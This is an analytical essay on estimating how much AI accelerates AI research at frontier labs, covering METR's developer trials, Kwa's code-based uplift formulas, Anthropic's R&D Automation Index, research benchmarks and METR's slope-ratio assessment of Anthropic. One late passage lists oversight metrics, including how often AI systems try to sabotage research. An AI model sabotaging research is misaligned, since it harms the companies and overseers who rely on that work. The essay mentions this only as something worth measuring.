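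The published data give some idea of how large the real bias was. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed them and found that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. These differences support METR's concern, since developers would hold back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

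TFD then roughly adjusted for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones were like the most favourable in the data. This gave a time saving of about 20%, or a speed-up of 1.25. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured large savings and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. One participant told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. If such tasks made up a fifth of a developer's work, measured in hours without AI, and AI saved 6% on the rest, the overall saving would be 23%, or 48% if they made up half.

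A developer who can do a 20-hour task in two hours with an AI agent may also take on many tasks that weren't worth 20 hours. METR noticed that developers with agents had begun to choose different kinds of task. Including all the extra tasks in a trial would remove the bias in the estimate of time saved, but it would exaggerate the gain in value, as survey questions about speed do.

### The lack of trials on AI researchers

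No published trial seems to have randomly given or denied AI to researchers at a leading AI company. In April 2026, *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* treated controlled evaluation of research done with AI agents as an unfilled gap, and relied on studies of programmers and customer-support staff to suggest how large the gains might be. METR's list of its *Notes* up to mid-November 2026 includes no newer productivity trial. METR's list of the data it saw at Anthropic, as thezvi quotes it, mentions surveys, interviews and counts of code, but no such trial.

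*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) comes closest to studying the people whose speedup we want to measure. Twelve applied AI researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. They found AI useful for reviewing literature and carrying out plans they had already specified, but had trouble checking and combining its output before the deadline. All three teams could use AI, so we can't tell from the session whether it made them faster.

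Trials should also measure work done after the first version of the code is finished. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used coding agents solved their initial task more accurately than those who worked without them, but understood the code less well and did no better when they had to extend it. Researchers often extend old code to run new experiments. A trial that stops timing when the first version works would count the time AI saves but miss any time people later lose because they don't understand the code.

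### What a trial inside a laboratory would need

An AI company assigns its staff's work, so it could avoid the worst problem of METR's follow-up by drawing tasks at random from the existing queue, instead of asking for volunteers, and requiring people to finish the tasks they are given. Coding is the easiest part to time, but the tasks should also include choosing ideas, designing experiments and interpreting results, in proportion to the time they used to take. People who don't know which tasks were done with AI should judge the quality of the work. The company should count researchers' working hours separately from the hours an experiment spends waiting for chips, because only the first measures how much AI helps the researcher.

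A trial doesn't need a large number of tasks. METR's first interval implies that similar tasks often differed in length by a factor of nearly two, even after adjusting for the forecasts. With that much variation, 300 tasks would still be enough to estimate a speed-up of 1.7 with a range of about 1.5 to 2.

The amount of extra work a trial takes depends mostly on how much AI speeds people up. Suppose each of the 300 tasks takes two hours with AI, and people must do half of them without it. If AI makes people 1.5 times as fast, the trial takes an extra 150 hours of work. If it makes them four times as fast, the trial takes an extra 900 hours, and at ten times it takes an extra 2,700, or nearly a year and a half of one person's time. A large AI company could spare even that. Persuading researchers to work at a tenth of their usual speed is harder, particularly if they fear falling behind colleagues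 or competitors.

Trials on short tasks measure only task speed-up. To measure researcher uplift, a company would need to randomise whole projects, which would also make the trial slow. A project that takes four weeks with AI would take 16 weeks without it at an uplift of four, and 40 weeks at an uplift of ten. By the time the last project ended, the company would probably be using a better model. The AEA RCT Registry lists a 24-month trial of an AI research tool for young economists. A trial that long would be far too slow to give a warning about AI research. A company could instead stop every project after four weeks and have judges compare what each had achieved. This would be quicker, but the result would depend on the judges' opinions of how much a half-finished project is worth.

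METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer people avoid working without AI. It also suggests giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop people from holding back tasks that suit AI but would make the work less realistic. Another option is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each person works either always with AI or always without it. That would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise because people differ so much in speed.

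Randomising which weeks researchers work without AI would be a reasonable compromise inside a company. If 40 researchers each gave up AI for two randomly chosen weeks, the company would lose about 27 researcher-weeks of output at an uplift of 1.5, 60 at an uplift of four, and never more than 80. Researchers would need to learn their weeks at the last moment, or they would save their most AI-friendly work for the weeks when they had AI. The first days without it would probably go unusually badly because people would be out of practice. A longer break would give them time to adapt, but the company would lose more output.

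Even a well-run trial would miss some of AI's total benefit to the company, because a researcher who gives up AI for a week still uses software and training data that AI helped to make, and can ask colleagues who still have it. The trial could also overstate the benefit, because a few researchers with AI can run all the extra experiments they think of, while a whole company of them would have to queue for the same chips. Randomising entire teams would reduce the first problem somewhat, but few companies have enough comparable teams.

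Once working without AI becomes impractical, a company could withhold only its newest model from the control group. The economists' trial takes a similar approach by giving the control group a general-purpose AI. The company could then multiply the results of successive trials to estimate the total speedup. If each of four successive models made researchers 1.4 times as fast as the one before, the total speedup would be about 3.8 times. But errors would multiply too, so if every comparison were 10% too high, the total would be 46% too high. A later trial also could not replace a comparison that the company had skipped. A company using this method should therefore begin while its researchers can still work without AI, and repeat the comparison with every major model.

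## Counting code, delegated work and test results

Companies already record how much code people merge, which tasks they hand over to AI, and how each new model scores on research problems. These records might show whether AI is speeding up their research. Using them costs less than running a trial and doesn't require anyone to work without AI. But none of them measures research speed directly, so estimating a speedup multiplier from any of them requires further assumptions.

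### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code by the second quarter of 2026 is in the number of lines each contributor merges into the company's shared codebase per day. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this number was flat from 2021 to 2024, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this increase implies for researcher uplift. He assumed that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, that AI helps only with coding, and that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. He then applied a Cobb-Douglas function to coding and other work, which gives

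$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $U$ is researcher uplift, $M$ is the increase in code, and $\beta$ is the share of time that coding took before AI. With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the uplift is 2.83.

Kwa repeated the calculation with the CES function, written in terms of the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, which is 0 if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions and 1 for the Cobb-Douglas function. If AI makes an hour of coding $g$ times as productive and researchers divide their time in the best way, then

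$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)} \quad\text{and}\quad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Setting $M$ to 8 gives these results:

| $\sigma$ | Coding speed-up $g$ | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
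| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because researchers shift their time. If code is a poor substitute, they spend less time coding once it becomes fast, so they would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. That speed-up would also free most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up is enough for them to write eight times as much.

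This argument depends on researchers using their time well. If the proportions were fixed, they would never want more than twice as much code, because the rest of their research couldn't use it. Kwa concludes from the eightfold increase that the proportions aren't fixed. But one reader replied that someone confident that the rest of research is a hard bottleneck could equally conclude that most of the new code is useless.

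The small effect of $\sigma$ is also partly luck, because it nearly vanishes when $M$ is close to $e^2$, or about 7.4. If code output doubled again to 16 times the old level, the uplift would be 3.2 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 5 at $\sigma = 2$. $\beta$ matters a lot even now. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding used to take 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%, so the uplift exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third. Kwa says he is very uncertain about $\beta$, but keeps it at a half throughout.

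### How much the extra code is worth

Kwa considers several reasons why a new line of code might be worth less than an old one. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code that a large experiment depends on. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI also tends to write more lines of code for the same task. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the uplift is around 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output has more than tripled since then, and the newer models don't seem much wordier.

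Code that works but isn't very useful is harder to correct for. Anthropic reports that in April Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and that the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it was probably worth far less than four years of an engineer's time. One of Kwa's colleagues at METR objected that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and half of it nearly worthless. That would leave only about 2.5 times as much useful code, for which Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Another reader noted that much of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which earn money but don't necessarily speed up research.

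The average may also be misleading. Suppose a tenth of contributors merge 44 times as much code as before and the rest merge four times as much. The average increase is still eightfold, but applying the formula to each person gives an average uplift of 2.5 instead of 2.8.

Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. I am less confident than Kwa that the uplift is above 2, because the plausible corrections for wordiness and low value are large and they multiply. But AI also helps with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.2.

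Kwa expects Anthropic to reach its threshold at an uplift of about 3.5. The threshold is about overall progress, but with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 3.5 doubles only software progress. If training compute supplies a third to a half of overall progress, overall progress would be only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's best guess for the second quarter of 2026 is an uplift of 2.5, which would make overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

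### From code to finished software

Companies can also count units larger than lines of code, such as pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests. Wordy code affects this count less than it affects a line count, but the count rises if people split the same work into smaller changes. If coding is half of the job, the 2.09 figure would imply an overall uplift of about 1.4.

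Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. If these two figures can be paired, 2.8 times the activity produced 1.3 times the releases, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25 instead of Kwa's 0.5. With that exponent, Anthropic's eightfold increase would imply an uplift of only 1.7. This is a rough comparison, since 180% is the top of a range, a release may contain more than it used to, and most AI research doesn't end in a release. But it suggests that much of the extra code gets held up before it reaches users.

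Human review is one of the things that holds up delegated work at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase didn't come only from hiring more productive people. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Adding the agents' hours to the employees' would suggest a workforce seven times as large, but the agents work in parallel and much of their output waits for a person to review it.

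### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a more direct measure of delegation, a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index takes its scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, much as the US O\*NET database does for about 1,000 occupations, and rates each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic calls these levels AL0 to AL5.

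| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Nearly everything |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, decide, and put the pieces together |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
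| AL5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages and documents, and used its own Claude models to rate the work. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

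According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The difference between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely someone directed the task, and a Slack message about a finished experiment may not show how often the person who wrote it had to step in. Ratings could also drift if a newer Claude gives the same record a higher rating. Anthropic could test for this by having one model rate the February and August records together, without dates, and having people rate a random sample of both.

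### Why a share of tasks is not a speed

Even if every rating is right, the index doesn't tell us how much time AI saves. Suppose the percentages refer to the hours that the work would have taken without AI, so that 26% is at AL4, 64% is at AL3, and AI doesn't help with the remaining 10%. The uplift then depends on how much human time the tasks at each level still take:

| Human time left at AL4 | Human time left at AL3 | Uplift |
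|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9/10 | 1.2 |
| 1/10 | 2/3 | 1.8 |
| 1/10 | 1/3 | 2.9 |

The same index can therefore mean that AI barely matters or that it has nearly tripled researchers' output. The rise since February is equally hard to interpret. If we use the middle row and assume that the work Claude now leads was at AL3 in February, uplift rose by about a quarter, from 1.4 to 1.8. Over the same period, the share of work that Claude leads rose more than 26-fold.

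The share can rise even when nothing gets faster. If researchers do the same 100 tasks as before, at the same speed, and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share is 35 out of 135, or 26%. Conversely, if the time a person needs to supervise an AL4 task falls from a day to an hour, uplift rises but the index stays the same.

To calculate an uplift from the index, Anthropic would have to weight tasks by how long they took before AI, record how much human time they take now, and discount extra tasks according to their value. It could do this for a sample of perhaps a few hundred tasks. Epoch AI adds that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

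### Tests of research skills

A company can also test its models on research tasks before its staff have used them much. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, scoring about as high as the test allows. Once that happens, the test can't measure further improvement. Stanford HAI (2026) finds that evaluations their designers expected to remain challenging for years are now saturated in months.

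Even with a harder benchmark, researchers would still have to work out what its score means for real research. Chan and colleagues point out that current tests mostly cover software engineering, that their goals are clearer than those of real projects, and that the answers may have leaked into training data. They add that models take the tests alone but usually work with people in practice. METR similarly explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour time horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours than to a day's work by someone who knows the project. To turn any of these scores into a multiplier, researchers must assume how much of the company's research resembles the test and how much human time a success saves in that research.

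Anthropic gives every new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold speed-up is for one program that had a lot of room for improvement. It doesn't measure how much faster AI research is going, and Anthropic warns against reading more into it. The comparison between models is more informative, because it shows that they are improving very fast at reaching a fixed goal by trial and error.

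Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than its researchers had. It picked 129 moments in past work when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and showed Claude only what had happened up to then. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged the suggestions. Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. A company that always followed the model's advice would therefore avoid some detours but abandon many good directions, and we can't tell which effect is larger without knowing how common detours are.

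### When agents cost more than people

Most benchmarks don't account for what a result costs. METR (2026) addressed this in July with the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents do better than people on smaller budgets but worse on larger ones. METR's explanation is that an agent quickly finds the improvements it can, and running it again mostly turns up the same ones, while people can continue to find others.

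METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. Two prolific contestants told METR that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work, which METR valued at roughly $2,500. By that estimate, an agent that makes training 1.2% faster for $3,000 is as cost-effective as a person.

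METR started agents from the speedrun's 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. It spent more than $10,000 and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and about $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. At the contestants' average pace since 2024, 1.5% is about three days of progress. METR concluded that agents working alone had not dramatically changed progress on the speedrun.

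Redwood Research, by contrast, estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. Both findings can be true, because agents are very cheap at tasks they can finish, but the speedrun is open-ended and they run out of good ideas long before people do. Much of AI research is probably more like the speedrun in this respect.

Still, the result is a poor guide to late 2026. METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and it thinks its agents ran experiments inefficiently. It also measured only agents working alone, although most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people using AI as an assistant. Calculating a multiplier would require a third curve for people working with AI, and METR says measuring that curve would ideally take a controlled experiment. The measure is more useful as a sign of approaching automation.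 If agents' returns stopped diminishing faster than people's, the two curves would no longer cross. METR notes that this would count as automated research by many definitions if it held across frontier AI research.

### Open-ended research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

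How much time an AI agent saves depends mainly on its failures. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours by hand, and she instead spends one hour instructing the agent and checking its work. The agent succeeds 70% of the time, but half of its successes need another hour of her help, and she does the failed tasks herself. She then spends 3.2 hours per task on average, a speed-up of 1.9. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, the speed-up would be 2.9. If a company reports only the length of the tasks its agents can do, most of the numbers needed for this calculation are missing.

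In April, Anthropic gave agents the more open-ended problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

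Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) removed some of this help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome on one of the questions. Two cases are too few to show much about how often agents fail, since agents that succeeded 75% of the time would still fail both about one time in 16. Still, the difference from Anthropic's experiment is what we would expect if agents are much better at raising a score than at deciding what counts as a good answer. Research that depends on such decisions might continue to limit the pace even when AI writes all the code.

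### Which other records to keep

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together, because each has different weaknesses. Several would supply numbers that the calculations above had to assume:

| Record | What it adds to an estimate of speed | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | The pace of software progress, but not its cause | Companies |
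| Researchers' time on each activity | The share of time spent coding, before and after AI | Companies, with software from outside groups |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Growth in human labour | Companies, or outsiders using public sources |
| Compute spent on each activity | Growth in experiment compute and in the use of AI for research | Companies, or outsiders using public sources; governments in confidence |
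| Compute as a share of research spending | How far research has shifted from people to machines | Companies; governments in confidence |

Time records would be particularly useful for checking Kwa's estimate. Code is a poor substitute for the other work of Anthropic's researchers if they now spend 17% of their time coding, compared with half before AI, and a good substitute if they spend 83%. Even a rough figure would help predict how uplift would change if code output doubled again.

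Most of the remaining metrics concern oversight. They include how often AI systems try to sabotage research, how many defects human reviewers miss, and which actions AI may take without approval. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare safety teams with other teams, since a single company-wide multiplier could hide safety work falling behind.

Companies have reasons to keep some of this private. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that outside knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company pulling ahead, so whoever receives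 the reports should see each company's figures separately.

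## Reading the speed-up from capability trends

A capability trend measures the results of AI research instead of the work that goes into it. If a company's models have begun to improve faster, its research is progressing faster, whatever its staff believe about their own productivity. But the trend doesn't show why. Analysts therefore estimate the speed-up first and then AI's share of it, and the second estimate is much less reliable.

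### The slope ratio

The usual method has five steps:

1. Score every model on one index and plot the scores against time.
2. Keep the models that set a new record for the company.
3. Choose a break date, and fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.
5. Ask what caused the change.

Suppose a company's best score rose by 13 points in the 19 months before the break and by 15.6 points in the 12 months after it. The slope increased from 0.68 to 1.3 points a month, so the score rose 1.9 times as fast after the break. At the old pace, the last 15.6 points would have taken nearly 23 months.

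The analyst must date all models the same way. Suppose the company releases its models four months after training ends. If the analyst dates the old models by release and the newest by the end of training, 16 months of progress will look like 12, and a true ratio of 1.4 will come out as 1.9.

### What a point on the index means

No single benchmark covers enough years for this method, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later ones pass nearly all of an easy test. The ECI therefore combines many benchmarks with a statistical model like those that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

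$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $p_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best fit all the known scores at once, and a model's index score is its $C$ on a convenient scale. If $a_b$ is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model 30 points above it scores 95%.

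*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post on the blog abstatisticalconsulting, explains that Anthropic's AECI uses the same method but adds results from the company's internal benchmarks. Anthropic published the first AECI scores only as a chart, so the consultant who writes the blog had to read the values off it.

The size of a point doesn't affect the slope ratio, since doubling every score would double both slopes. But a point must represent the same amount of improvement across the whole scale. If 1.2 points at the top represent as much improvement as one point lower down, a true ratio of about 1.6 will look like 1.9. The slope ratio also equals the ratio of growth rates in effective compute only if every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

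The scale is hardest to keep uniform where models have nearly saturated the benchmarks. Under the formula, a rise from 96% to 98% on a test counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. On a 200-question test, the rise from 96% to 98% is four questions, so a few errors in the answer key could create or hide it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's warning that models increasingly saturate Anthropic's benchmarks.

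The set of benchmarks also changes. Anthropic calculated the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. abstatisticalconsulting reports in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that all the values on Anthropic's new chart differed slightly from before, so the relationship between AECI and METR's time horizons had to be recalculated. Small shifts do little harm if the company rescores every model on the same tests, but joining old scores from one set of tests to new scores from another could produce a change in slope that doesn't reflect a change in the models' progress.

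### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR applied the slope ratio to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny, and included interviews with about 15 key Anthropic employees. thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data, which included benchmark scores for internal models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many areas, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of which staff had produced which improvements. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. It assigned two researchers to the work who METR thought knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration.

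Relying on the company's own experts is risky, but METR had some safeguards. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so the assessment doesn't show whether safety research kept up.

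The AECI scores included Anthropic's three newest unreleased models and an unreleased model from 2022. With a break in October 2025, the slope ratio was 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress over the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

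Taking METR's other evidence into account as well, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them, and they disagreed about some of the evidence. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR reasoned that research gets harder over time and depends on growing compute, so the other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to double the pace. That expectation makes it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one.

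The judgement range of 1.3 to 3 is rightly wider than the statistical interval, because a confidence interval for a slope ratio mostly reflects how far the scores scatter around the two lines and leaves out doubts about which models, benchmarks and dates to use. METR therefore repeated the analysis with different choices of these. Bot Mutiny gives the range of results as 1.1 to 2.9, while Rodriguez says almost every version came out at around twice as fast. Both can be true if only a few unusual choices gave the low results. But 1.1 would mean almost nothing had changed, so anyone relying on the 1.9 should find out which choices lead to 1.1 and whether there is a good reason to reject them.

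### Anthropic's past and everyone else's

Bot Mutiny also reports that METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Rodriguez, METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than theirs.

Suppose the company in the invented example was four points behind the world's best model at the break and drew level a year later. It gained 15.6 points, while the world's best score rose by 11.6. If the world's best score had also been rising by 8.2 points per year before the break, the ratio for the whole industry is 1.4. Catching up is easier than leading because competitors have already shown what works, so some of the company's extra speed may have nothing to do with AI.

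The second explanation works in the opposite direction. If competitors had trained their models towards the tests, their earlier scores were too high, and the best score rose by less than the true improvement when a less tuned model from Anthropic took the lead. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests instead that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its AECI scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests. An outside group could check this by running Anthropic's old and new models on tests that no developer has seen.

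The trend for all developers has its own bias, because it can steepen without anyone's research speeding up. Suppose one company steadily gains 8 points a year and another starts lower but steadily gains 14. The best score in the world will rise by 8 points a year until the second company overtakes the first, and by 14 from then on. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of the total moved towards tenfold as Anthropic's share grew.

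Anthropic's own past is therefore the better baseline for its multiplier, but the 1.4 is still a reason for caution. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test whether catching up could explain the result. He expected to cast doubt on METR's finding, but the test convinced him of it.

### The break date and the slow baseline

The slope ratio can change a lot with the break date. Suppose that the company in the example really kept its old pace until six months after the break, and then gained 11.5 points in the last six months. The same scores give three different ratios:

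| Break date | Slope before (points a month) | Slope after (points a month) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months earlier | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1.6 |
| As in the example | 0.68 | 1.30 | 1.9 |
| Six months later | 0.68 | 1.92 | 2.8 |

Anthropic and METR have used different dates. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the technical document published with the model), Anthropic fitted its baseline to eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. That baseline, about 13.6 points a year, includes some months that METR counts in the fast period. If progress was already faster in those months, including them raises the baseline and lowers the ratio.

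An analyst who picks the date at which the line seems to bend most will also exaggerate the bend, because some of it is due to chance. It helps to have a reason for choosing the date that doesn't depend on the scores. Rodriguez points out that Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours at a time around October 2025. This gives some support to METR's choice, but models improve every few months, so nearly any date would coincide with some new ability.

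The pace may also have risen gradually, without a break. If it grew smoothly by two thirds every year, comparing 12 months with the previous 19 would still give a ratio of 1.9. But the pace at the end of the period would be about 2.4 times the earlier average, and still rising. METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently increased further.

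To choose between these shapes using the data, Epoch AI compared a single straight line, a line that may bend once at a date chosen by the computer, separate lines for reasoning models and others, and several smooth curves. It decided whether to include the bend using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a more complicated trend only if it fits the scores enough better to justify the extra parameters. However, Anthropic has released so few models since October 2025 that such a test will often fail to distinguish a bend from a curve.

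An unusually slow baseline would also inflate the ratio. METR acknowledges reasons to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. If the company's normal growth rate were a quarter higher than in those years, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

Industry-wide trends reduce this worry in one way and add to it in another. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after the industry's pace had nearly doubled. If Anthropic shared in that acceleration, METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that was already fast. Anthropic's policy requires a similar comparison, with the fastest extended rate of progress the company has observed without significant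 AI help.

But the ratio was also 1.9 in April 2024, when AI could hardly have doubled the pace of research. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A new way of training models can therefore produce an acceleration that is as large as the one METR found and lasts well over a year. A slope ratio of 1.9 is by itself weak evidence that AI is speeding up research, so METR's conclusion about the cause has to rest on its other evidence.

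### One large jump or a steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the objection that Rodriguez considers the strongest. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much bigger training run than earlier Anthropic models, and such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Ord argues that if we allow for this jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

The jump was large. The Opus 4.7 system card puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, which is about five months of progress at 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was only one point above the trend. We would expect this pattern if the extra ability came from Mythos's size and not from faster research, but research that mainly helps large models would also produce it.

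We can estimate how much bigger the training run would have to be. With Ord's figure of 1.4, about four of the 15.6 points in the invented example were a one-off gain. If compute supplied half of the old progress, and training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, as Anthropic once estimated for the industry, then each 4.2-fold increase added about four points. The run would therefore have to be roughly four times larger than the company's compute trend predicted. If compute supplied only a third of the progress, it would have to be eight to nine times larger.

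*Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic trained Mythos with around $10^{27}$ operations, roughly in line with Epoch AI's longer trend in training compute. The run may still have been above Anthropic's own trend. If so, later models could return to a slower pace.

The later models are the best test of whether research has sped up or scores only made a one-off jump. After a one-off jump, scores should rise along a line parallel to the old one, whereas if research has sped up, the new line should be steeper. thezvi says that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Three models over a few months can't determine the slope precisely, but they make a purely temporary jump less likely.

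Rodriguez reports another reply, from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the test scores aren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. METR states that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reason to give METR's judgement some weight, but Ord can't see that evidence, so he can't respond to it.

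Ord's objection and the catching-up objection can overlap, so subtracting points for each may count the same gain twice. If a company catches up by training a larger model, both objections concern the same points. In the example, subtracting four points for each would leave 7.6 points in the last year, slightly less than the old pace, and the acceleration would disappear.

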